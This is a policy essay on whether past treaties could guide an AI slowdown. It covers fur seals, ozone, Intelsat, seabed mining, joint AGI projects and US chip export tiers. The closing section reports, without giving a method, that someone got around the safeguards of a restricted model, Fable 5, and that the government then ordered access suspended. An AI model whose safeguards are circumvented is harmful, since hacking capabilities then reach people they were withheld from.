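| United States | 180,000 skins ($6.3 million), if the land catch stayed at its 1911 level | 183,400 skins ($6.4 million) |
| Japan | 97,000 skins ($3.4 million), minus the cost of ships and crews | 39,300 skins ($1.4 million) |
| Canada | Almost nothing, since its fleet had stopped hunting | 39,300 skins ($1.4 million) |

This understates the American gain, because the land catch would probably have kept falling without the treaty, and the treaty would leave a much larger herd in 1926. Japan gained from the treaty if less than about 40% of its sealing revenue was profit. That seems likely, since its 30 ships shared 12,700 skins, or about 420 each, worth less than $15,000 per ship for the season. Japan also got a share of the Russian harvest and protection for its own herd. Russia was in a similar position to the United States,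 but with a smaller herd.

Canada gained the most relative to what it gave up. It was paid to give up a legal right that its sealers had mostly stopped using. This was still valuable to the United States, because Canadian ships could have returned as soon as the herd recovered. A trailing AI developer could ask for payment on the same grounds, even if it had been about to give up on frontier models.

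The House Committee on Foreign Affairs also expected that the treaty's partners would stay beyond the first 15 years only if their share was worth more than the profits of hunting at sea. By then, it predicted, the larger number of seals would make such hunting "immensely profitable". The treaty's success would therefore make it harder to keep the partners in. Gan's model of an AI pause has the same problem, since chips accumulate while both sides wait.

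### The herd recovered and Japan left

The Pribilof herd grew from 132,279 seals in 1910 to 581,453 in 1921, according to the Department of Commerce's *Fur-Seal Skin Sales* (1922). The Bureau of Fisheries had expected the herd to number 537,000 in 1926. By the end of 1921 the United States had paid Britain and Japan $505,434.64 each.

Later counts are less certain. *Protection of Fur Seals in the North Pacific*, a note in the *Polar Record*, gives over 3.6 million seals for 1947. NMFS, the American fisheries agency, estimates the herd at 2.0 to 2.2 million in the 1950s. Even the lower estimate is about ten times the 216,000 that AFSC's *Fur seal harvest on St. Paul Island* gives for 1912.

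The convention had a guaranteed term of 15 years and lasted 30. On 23 October 1940 Japan gave the required year's notice to end it. Grew (1940), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, passed on Japan's terms for a replacement, under which hunting at sea would be legal, the members would hold the total number of seals at 850,000, and nobody would share skins. Japan had complained for years that the growing herd ate fish that Japanese fishermen wanted.

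Japan's share was still large. The Pribilof harvest reached 95,016 skins in 1941, and 15% of that is about 14,250, more than the whole Japanese fleet took at sea in 1911. But with the herd ten times as large, anyone who went back to hunting could also take far more. In a telegram of June 1941, Grew guessed that Japan might be hoping for large profits, or retaliating because the United States had ended the two countries' commercial treaty. He doubted that the profits would be large, since import rules would probably keep the skins out of the American market.

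Japan attacked Pearl Harbor six weeks after the convention lapsed, so the share of skins was not the main issue between Japan and the United States. The United States and Canada protected the herd under a provisional agreement, and in 1957 all four powers signed a new convention that again banned commercial hunting at sea and shared the skins. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* stresses the new convention's penalty clause. If the members couldn't agree on how to remedy a violation, any of them could end the whole treaty nine months later. A country that cheated would then lose its share of the skins and face competition from everyone else's ships.

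The herd later shrank for other reasons. The members had about 315,000 females killed on land between 1956 and 1968, hoping to make the herd more productive, but this explains only part of the decline. The latest estimate is about 627,000 seals. The 1957 convention lapsed in 1984.

### Why China and India held out over ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Under the original text, industrial countries had to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could meet each limit ten years later, and could increase their use to that level in the meantime.

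China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Americans used over a kilogram of CFCs per person each year, while Chinese and Indians used a small fraction of that and had done little of the damage to the ozone layer. Both governments expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerators. Substitutes for CFCs cost more, and a few Western companies held much of the technology for making them. The treaty's ten-year delay for developing countries postponed this expense without reducing it, and a country that used the delay to build CFC factories would have had to scrap or convert them later.

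China and India's refusal to join mattered because of their large populations. At 0.3 kilograms per person, their two billion people would have used 600,000 tonnes a year, over half of world use in 1986 and enough to cancel the cuts by industrial countries. Both said they would join if rich countries paid for the change and shared the technology.

The American government at first opposed a new fund, partly because it feared the fund would set a precedent for climate change. It dropped its opposition shortly before the parties met in London in June 1990, and the London amendment stated that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems. The parties also agreed there to eliminate CFCs, which made the participation of developing countries more valuable and more expensive.

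The parties gave the Multilateral Fund $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Without the increase, other developing countries would have had to share the original $160 million with two very large new members. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the budget rose to $240 million.

### Paying the extra cost

The fund pays "incremental costs", meaning the extra money a company spends because of the treaty. For example, a hypothetical refrigerator factory needs $900,000 of new equipment. The new coolant adds $200,000 to its running costs over the limited period that the fund covers, while the new process saves $100,000 in materials, so the incremental cost is $1 million. If a foreign company owns a quarter of the factory, the fund leaves out that quarter and pays $750,000.

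Companies have a reason to exaggerate their costs, so the fund limits how much it will pay per kilogram of CFCs eliminated in each industry. It also refused to pay for converting production capacity installed after July 1995, so that nobody could build a CFC plant just to be paid for closing it. An AI agreement that paid countries to retire chips would need a similar cut-off date.

Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the committee that runs the fund, and decisions need a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. The London amendment acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the money and technology they receive. A country that thinks the support is inadequate can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the others can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have considered the complaint. A similar clause would have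 helped Iran in 2018, when the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions.

Since 1991 the fund has approved more than $4 billion of projects. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million, largely because it now also helps countries replace hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that took over from CFCs. In 1999 it agreed to give two of the largest CFC producers, China and India, $150 million and $82 million to end their production, releasing the money year by year as auditors confirmed the cuts. China stopped ordinary production in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline.

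This formula is much less generous than the fur seal treaty. Japan got a share of the surplus, whereas the fund tries to leave a recipient no worse off than before. A country that receives exactly its incremental cost still needs some other reason to join.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

From 1990, members could no longer import CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they could no longer export CFCs to them. They also stopped importing products from those countries that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty raised the possibility of banning goods merely made with CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them, but the parties decided in 1993 that this wasn't practical.

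The trade ban hurt outsiders more as the treaty grew. When only a few countries belonged, an outsider could sell its refrigerators elsewhere, but once most large markets were inside, staying out meant losing most customers and many suppliers. This put pressure on South Korea, a large exporter, which joined in 1992. The ban also kept CFC producers from moving to countries without limits and selling back to members. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so the penalty was for failing to comply.

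Every UN member state had joined the ozone treaty by 2009, but it's hard to separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the fund, because both started at about the same time. India and China probably cared more about the money, since their factories mostly served customers at home. Without payments, the ban would have looked like rich countries using their markets to impose a cost on poor ones, and it might have provoked a rival bloc of CFC users. But countries could have stayed out and waited for a better offer if there had been no ban.

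FAO argues that the Montreal Protocol may have achieved little that countries wouldn't have done alone, since the United States had already banned CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. It cites a 1988 American government estimate that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and yield it $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country took part. If every country took part, the estimated benefits rose to $3,575 billion.

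These figures show that the United States would have acted anyway. But they also put the value to Americans of other countries' cuts at $2.2 trillion, while the United States contributed about $60 million to the first fund. Neither China nor India had agreed to give up CFCs before there was a fund, so FAO's argument fits the rich countries much better than it fits those two.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

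Both treaties needed agreement from only a few parties. Four countries mattered for seals, and although nearly 200 joined the ozone treaty, only about two dozen made CFCs. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, with two leading states and a handful of companies. But Japan had no part in the 1893 ruling, and by 1911 it had the only sealing fleet that mattered. An AI agreement would need terms for newcomers, ideally set before they have a laboratory to bargain with.

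Under the fur seal and ozone treaties, officials could count skins on a beach and tonnes of CFCs at a factory gate. They could also count AI chips, but a slowdown limits capability, which is much harder to measure. Revenue is only somewhat easier to measure, because a company that sells advertising and cloud services along with AI can choose how much of its income to call AI revenue. The windfall clause, a proposal that AI firms give away part of any enormous profits, has the same problem.

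Sealers had to take ships to sea and then sell in a few markets. CFCs end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. Ozone takes decades to recover, so several years of cheating did only modest damage. A secret training run leaves no such trace, and in Gan's example a follower needs at most a year to reach the frontier.

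Substitutes made it fairly cheap to give up CFCs, because a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold. An existing AI model is likewise a reasonable substitute for the next one in most offices and hospitals, though not for a government that wants a military lead. An incremental-cost formula could compensate China for a year's delay in better medical software, but it couldn't put a price on a lost chance of finishing first. The ozone fund's largest three-year budget is less than one big AI data centre costs, so an AI fund on that scale would suit poorer countries but matter very little to China.

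The two treaties also produced different kinds of gains. The fur seal treaty led to more seals and therefore more skins, which the members could divide. A slowdown would mainly lower the risk of disaster, which would benefit every country whether or not it signed, and it might reduce AI revenue for years. Governments would therefore have to fund payments from their ordinary budgets, as they did for ozone. Even very large payments would be worthwhile if governments believed the risk was large. The American government believed its own ozone estimates, but it's not clear that either the American or the Chinese government believes the equivalent about AI.

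Trade restrictions are the part of these treaties that AI suppliers could copy most easily, because few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. But the Montreal Protocol's trade ban ended for any country that joined or could show that it complied. American chip controls apply to China however carefully its laboratories behave, so they give China no reason to accept a limit. For the controls to work as the Montreal ban did, Washington would have to promise to relax them if China kept the agreement, which Amodei doesn't propose.

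## Joint ownership, from Intelsat and the seabed authority to a shared AI project

A leader that promises chips or money can stop delivering, as suppliers did in several of the nuclear deals. A country might be harder to cut off if it owns part of the institution that produces the benefit and votes on how to run it. Owning a share isn't enough, since Iran's stake in Eurodif never brought it any uranium. The part-owner also needs some way to stop the leader from acting alone. The most successful precedent is Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The plan to share deep-seabed minerals went much worse because the leading country refused the terms.

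### Why allies accepted an American majority

In the early 1960s only the United States had launched communications satellites, and it could have built a system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it didn't. The telephone company AT&T was planning a network that would mainly have served rich countries, whereas President Kennedy wanted a quick success in space and influence in the developing world. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, and directed it to set up a global system with other nations. Comsat also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

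The interim agreement of August 1964 listed 19 prospective members. Under its terms (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member owned the satellites in proportion to what it paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million, and its votes equalled its percentage. Negotiators based the percentages on forecasts of telephone traffic, giving Comsat 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Later members could receive at most 17% between them, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, so Comsat, which also managed the system, could never fall below about 50.6% (61 × 0.83).

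Comsat could therefore block any decision, but on 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the charges, it needed the support of members with another 12.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so Comsat also needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days about certain launches, contracts or budget items, Comsat needed only 8.5 extra votes, so Europe could delay the first satellites but not stop them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

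Intelsat's members received a return on their capital, and a share of the contracts if their companies' bids were as good as others'. They could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment, and the agreement left out rockets. Countries that didn't join could still lease channels (Slotten 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*), but membership added ownership, votes and technical knowledge.

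European governments accepted American dominance because they had no good alternative and expected to have one later. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) judged that Europe was several years from launching any communications satellite and many years from a competitive system. It said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak", and predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat run the interim one. They got a commitment to negotiate new terms, with a target date of 1 January 1970.

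The arrangement didn't bring in the Soviet Union, which gave no positive answer to several American approaches. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, Soviet officials questioned an American majority based on telephone traffic. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so that formula would have given Moscow few votes in a system run from Washington. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

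### How the majority ended

The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years late. The interim agreement had no end date, and the new one needed approval from members with two-thirds of the quotas, which was impossible without Comsat, so the United States could have held out longer. But it had already won the early decisions it cared about most, above all a system of geostationary satellites, which stay over one point on the Earth and can serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations.

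The new terms are in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| | 1964 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Quotas based on forecast traffic | Investment shares that follow actual use |
| American votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | No more than 40%, whatever its use |
| Important decisions | Comsat plus 12.5 votes | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
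| Management | Comsat | Comsat under contract for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate international systems | None for members | Members must consult Intelsat, which can only make recommendations |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but it couldn't stop a decision that all but three governors supported. Because shares followed use, a country that came to rely more on satellites owned more of them and had more say, without having to persuade the United States to reopen the treaty.

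The United States kept control of the rockets. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* proposed in January 1971 to guarantee launches for European regional satellites only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members found that these would do Intelsat no serious economic harm. Johnson thought such a majority very unlikely if the United States objected. Probably partly because of American launch policy, European governments decided in 1973 to build their own rocket, Ariane, which later took most of the commercial launch market. Part-ownership of the satellites hadn't removed Europe's motive to compete in the launch technology that the United States kept to itself.

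Intelsat had a near-monopoly for over a decade. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competition was in the national interest, Hecker (2005) told Congress in *Telecommunications*. A private rival began launching satellites in 1988, and fibre-optic cables took more of the traffic. Some of Intelsat's members also thought decisions among governments took too long. In 2001 Intelsat became a private company and gave its members shares in proportion to their investment. The members had sold these shares by early 2005.

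A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to supervise the company's public-service obligations, such as affordable connections for poor countries. According to its *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026), ITSO was still looking in June 2026 for ways to guarantee itself a minimum level of funding from the company. Poor countries had only a promise to rely on when the leader lost interest, while the investors had stakes they could sell.

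### The seabed treaty that the United States refused

In the 1960s mining companies became interested in manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Many lie outside any country's waters, on seabed that the UN General Assembly declared the "common heritage of mankind" in 1970. Developing countries had a majority in the negotiations that followed, but only a few industrial countries had companies that might be able to mine that deep.

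The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise. An applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The miner would pay $1 million a year before production. After that, it could pay either 5% of the value of its metal for ten years and 12% from then on, or a lower charge plus 35 to 70% of its net proceeds, depending on how profitable the mine was.

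A mining company also had to supply its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy equivalent technology on the open market. Developing countries that mined a reserved area had the same right. Member governments, mainly the rich ones, would lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine. An American company would have surveyed a site for its competitor, supplied the competitor's equipment and helped to pay for it. A production ceiling also protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

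The United States voted against the convention, and President Reagan announced in July 1982 that he wouldn't sign it. Britain and West Germany didn't sign either, while France and Japan signed but delayed ratifying. The United States objected to the compulsory technology transfer, the production ceiling and the voting rules. It would have had no veto in the Authority's council, and three-quarters of the members could eventually have changed the mining rules for everyone. It made no comparable objection to another article, under which coastal states pay up to 7% of the value of oil and minerals from the outer continental shelf, so money alone was probably not the obstacle. The American government didn't want to build up a competitor under rules that other countries could rewrite.

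The United States also had an alternative, because Congress had passed its own licensing law in 1980 and eight industrial countries had agreed in 1984 not to license overlapping sites. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without most of the countries that would have funded it. Meanwhile, low metal prices had made seabed mining look decades away, which made the promised revenue easier to give up.

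Another agreement in July 1994 removed the compulsory technology transfer, the production ceiling, the $1 million annual fee and the detailed payment schedule. Miners would instead pay rates similar to those for mining on land. Governments no longer had to finance the Enterprise, which would have to begin through joint ventures. Two groups, the largest consumers of the metals and the largest investors in seabed mining, each gained the power to block decisions in the council. The United States would have a guaranteed seat on the council if it joined.

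Germany, Japan and Britain joined the International Seabed Authority within three years of the 1994 agreement. The United States signed the agreement but never ratified it, even though developing countries had given up most of what they won in 1982. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. By the end of 2025 nobody had mined commercially under the Authority's rules, so it had no mining royalties to share.

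Intelsat's founders started with terms that suited the leading country, the United States, and improved them later. The seabed negotiators started with terms the United States hated, and an AI treaty written by a majority of the UN's members could easily repeat that mistake. But the countries behind in seabed mining had nothing that American miners needed, whereas the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips. Forethought thinks this dependence gives allies a stronger position than they had over satellites, though it might also slow the negotiations.

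### Four designs for a shared AI project

Several proposals would have governments develop frontier AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, develops the Intelsat comparison into a draft treaty. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) includes a proposal for a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "AI bridge powers", middle powers that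 could reach the frontier only by pooling their resources.

| Proposal | Who owns and votes | Who receives the models | Effect on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | United States 52%, eight other founders 15%, other countries and investors 33%; only countries vote | Members; outsiders that stop frontier training get cheap, restricted access | Faster at first, with the power to pause later |
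| Hausenloy and colleagues | Signatory states, collectively | Signatories share the benefits, beginning with scientific results | Slower |
| Belfield | Allied governments and companies, led by the United States | Participants, who also get access to advanced chips | Fewer allied projects, but still a race with China until it agrees to terms |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, through collective governance | Members, with guaranteed access | Another racer |

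In Forethought's proposal, the founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these major decisions, as could any four other founders acting together.

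All members would ban frontier training outside the project. A non-member that also stopped such training would be considered in good standing. It could trade in AI products, would be promised that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and would own part of the project. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the equity, with half divided equally and half by population.

If every country qualified, China would get roughly 0.9% of the project. In the earlier numerical example, racing was worth 4 to the follower out of a prize of 100, so 0.9% of the prize wouldn't be enough to make it stop. China could join as a non-founding member and buy a larger share. The formula looks more like a way to share fairly with the world than a way to get China to stop racing. Forethought also relies on a threat to cut off all AI-related trade between members and countries that keep training.

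The founders would have better protection than any party had in the nuclear deals. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted model, and unlocking the whole model would require the consent of two-thirds of them. An American president who broke the agreement would then risk losing the use of the model. A non-member would hold equity but would have no part of the model and no access to the kill switches, which would leave it in a weak position similar to Iran's in Eurodif.

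The draft also copies Intelsat's two stages, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964 the American lead was widely expected to shrink, so Europe could wait for a better deal. Forethought's 2025 paper acknowledges that the American lead in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to trade away later influence. By the time the permanent terms are negotiated, the project might no longer need its allies' researchers or chip factories. An ally would therefore be wise to ask for the 40% cap, or something like it, at the start.

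### Would a joint project slow anything down?

Intelsat was a way to build satellites faster, and joint ownership could likewise speed up AI development. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner. It hopes that a project so far ahead could pause for a few months at a time when the systems become most dangerous. This is possible, but governments that had spent enormous sums to get ahead would have to stop just when the results became most valuable.

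MAGIC would start with the slowdown, with signatories ordering cloud providers to refuse any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, the best model of 2023, which he puts at 2 × 10²⁵. Researchers inside the laboratory would first try to build provably safe systems no more capable than existing ones, and would build more capable ones only if they succeeded. Running such a facility anywhere else would itself be a violation, as in the plan that Baruch took to the United Nations.

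MAGIC's first products would be scientific results, such as medical breakthroughs, which members can copy at almost no cost. If safe general systems followed, members would share the economic gains too. This is a good offer for a country with no frontier laboratory, which would give up little and gain a say. The United States and China, however, would have to shut down their leading programmes at the start and wait for benefits that might never come. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible, so they leave out the hardest part of the bargain, which is getting these two countries to agree.

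Belfield argues that an allied partnership would be more legitimate and secure than competing projects run by companies or single states. It would begin with a pilot, grow, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Until that last phase, Beijing would face one very large rival instead of several smaller ones, which might persuade it either to negotiate or to speed up its own AI work. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of compute, and says the scenarios would be much less compelling if it didn't.

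The bridge-power plan goes furthest in the other direction, as Abecassis and colleagues want the partners to reach the frontier and then keep up with it or even pass it. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The weak point is computing power. For October 2025, their blueprint lists the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined.

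The European Union planned five centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, and the blueprint puts EU commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster alone will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028, so a partnership could perhaps afford one. Staying at the frontier would take much more.

A third frontier programme would add another party whose consent a slowdown needs. It could also help its members get a better deal because, like Canada with its sealing ships, they would have something to give up. Abecassis and colleagues themselves describe frontier models as valuable cards in future negotiations. But a programme built as a bargaining chip may acquire staff, customers and ministers who don't want to trade it away.

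Their main reason for building is that they fear depending on foreign suppliers. They don't think open-weight models solve this, because governments may stop companies from publishing models once the models are dangerous enough. If they are right, guaranteed access is worth more than today's three-month gap suggests. A slowdown agreement that gave these countries guaranteed access and a real vote might then remove much of their reason to race, but only if it came before they had spent the money.

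### Secrecy, slow decisions and concentrated power

A shared project with more members has more people who could leak or steal a model. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* argues that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make it undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that openness and security conflict. They would let many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research, and would vet results before sharing them, even with signatories. Forethought's 2025 paper similarly suggests full technical access for a small group, perhaps the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence.

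These are sensible precautions, but they make membership less valuable. European governments joined Intelsat partly to learn how satellites worked. A country that can only send questions to a model it helped pay for gets little more than an ordinary customer does, unless its vote can keep the service running.

Slow decisions helped end Intelsat as an intergovernmental body, and an AI project would have to react much faster. But the interim agreement took only two years to negotiate, because few governments took part and they postponed the hardest questions. Comsat then ran the system day to day. Forethought's version keeps both features and lets a simple majority settle most matters. Some delay before each larger training run is welcome anyway if the goal is a slowdown. Stopping has to be quick, and kill switches could allow that, though a founder able to use one alone could also threaten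 the others with it.

The objection about power is harder to answer. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that other countries might restrain a single leading state by threatening war or cutting off its chip supplies. They would have less chance against a consortium that included the whole chip supply chain and most of the possible opponents. Forethought replies that democracies in a coalition would insist on checks because each fears the others, and that this is safer than leaving the technology to one government. But it lists concentration of power among the main reasons to doubt that a coalition would be better than well-regulated private companies.

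A project is freest to slow down when it has no outside rival, but that is also when outsiders are least able to correct it. Checks would have to come from inside the project, where the United States would hold 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. The other founders could restrain it only with switches and encryption that the American government couldn't override on its own territory.

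## Access to chips and models as a reward for accepting rules

Suppliers of chips and models could also form a group that sells only to governments that accept common rules. Countries would then get access without sharing a laboratory or owning any part of the project that makes the chips and models. The United States has already tried several versions of this approach, though mostly to keep chips out of China rather than to get countries to slow AI development.

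### What members would give and get

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a group built around the United States and its democratic allies, which together account for over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home so that their developers meet common standards for preventing catastrophe. Those that gain most from AI would share the gains, especially with members in the Global South. All members would keep high-risk systems, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

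A central body would write the standards, and each government would enforce them at home, subject to inspections and reviews by other members. The group could expel a government that didn't comply, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. Recipients could choose among cash, training, subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, and computing capacity to run them. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed benefit would let a member leave with the chips and model weights (the trained parameters) it had received, much as India kept its Canadian reactor.

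In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed that an international organisation certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met common standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that uncertified AI had helped to produce, and could refuse to export chips to uncertified countries. Aviation works somewhat like this, since a country with poor safety oversight can lose access to other countries' airports. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Trager's group suggested regulating models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI law.

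The import ban would be hard to enforce, because a car looks the same whether or not an uncertified model helped to design it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Certification would also not cover military AI, which may be what the parties to a slowdown fear most.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies only on access to chips. Its members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country until an international agency had found that the country followed the agency's safety rules. Members would start with a register of who owns which chips, then add audits and on-chip security features, and only then refuse sales. Reports from six companies would be enough to start the register. The chips covered make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so trade in ordinary electronics could continue.

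| Proposal | What a country must do | What it gets | What it loses outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits if it gains most, enforce export controls | Chips, models and a choice of other benefits | Frontier hardware and software |
| Certification | Bring its regulation of civilian AI up to a common standard | Trade with certified countries | Export markets, and possibly chips |
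| Secure Chips Agreement | Follow the agency's safety rules, accept monitoring and track its chips | Advanced chips in large quantities | Advanced chips in large quantities |

None of these proposals requires a slowdown, and Belfield's agency would promote frontier AI. A group that wanted a slowdown could make a limit on capability one of its rules, but that would weaken its main penalty, which is cutting off the supply of new chips. Belfield expects this penalty to hurt because old chips soon fall behind. If everyone else's computing power doubles each year, a country that gets no new chips has half its former relative computing power after one year and an eighth after three. But if the members have agreed not to train larger models, an expelled country's old chips will stay competitive for much longer, and better algorithms will make them more useful every year.

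### The American chip tiers of 2025

The Biden administration announced its Framework for AI Diffusion in January 2025, a week before it left office. Under it, the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Each of the remaining countries, which included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027.

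Countries could get more chips in several ways. A government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A company that met American security standards could apply for up to 320,000 chips over two years. Any buyer could import about 1,700 chips a year without counting towards the national allowance. American cloud companies could also build data centres in these countries, but only if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country.

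The basic allowance of 50,000 H100s would be enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 in under 12 days. This assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At the same rate, even an exempt order of 1,700 chips could pass the 10²⁴-operation threshold for certification in 17 days. So the framework would have kept these countries well behind the frontier, but they could still have trained models that Trager's group would regulate.

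To get more chips, a country had to meet conditions concerning theft, smuggling and ties to China, but it did not have to accept any limit on its own AI development.

Many governments resented their place in the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies, although all 27 share a single market. The European Commission protested on the day of the announcement. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, lists Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO members, among the unhappy allies and argues that export controls should constrain adversaries rather than friends.

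In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. It objected that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Any government that had spent those four months preparing an agreement to double its allowance could no longer sign one.

A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) advised keeping some form of tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. Washington instead negotiated with countries one at a time, and the UAE did best. Its main AI company, G42, had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those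 it built at home. That November the Commerce Department let G42 and a Saudi company, Humain, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, more computing power than the framework's basic allowance for a country.

The UAE is probably the clearest case of a government changing its behaviour to get chips. But it gave up a supplier and paid in investment, and didn't agree to hold back its AI. Its supply also depends on licences that a later US administration could refuse to renew. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing the Gulf partnerships with safeguards to ensure that neither partner overtakes the United States in AI computing. It also wanted the United States to offer useful AI applications abroad, so that fewer governments would want frontier-scale computing of their own. That might help a slowdown too, because a country without a large cluster would have less computing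 power to use if it broke the agreement.

### Which governments got the restricted models of 2026

In 2026 companies began to withhold some models from the public because of their hacking abilities, and foreign governments had to ask for access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had identified thousands of software vulnerabilities. The company limited it to about 200 organisations, including the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). In June Anthropic gave selected partners a newer version, Mythos 5, and released Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to the public.

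Britain had access to Fable 5 earlier than most. Before the launch, its AI Security Institute helped test the model's safeguards, alongside the US government and private groups. Such access is closer to a trade than a gift, since the institute gave Anthropic expert testing in return.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could already do what the demonstration showed. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer.

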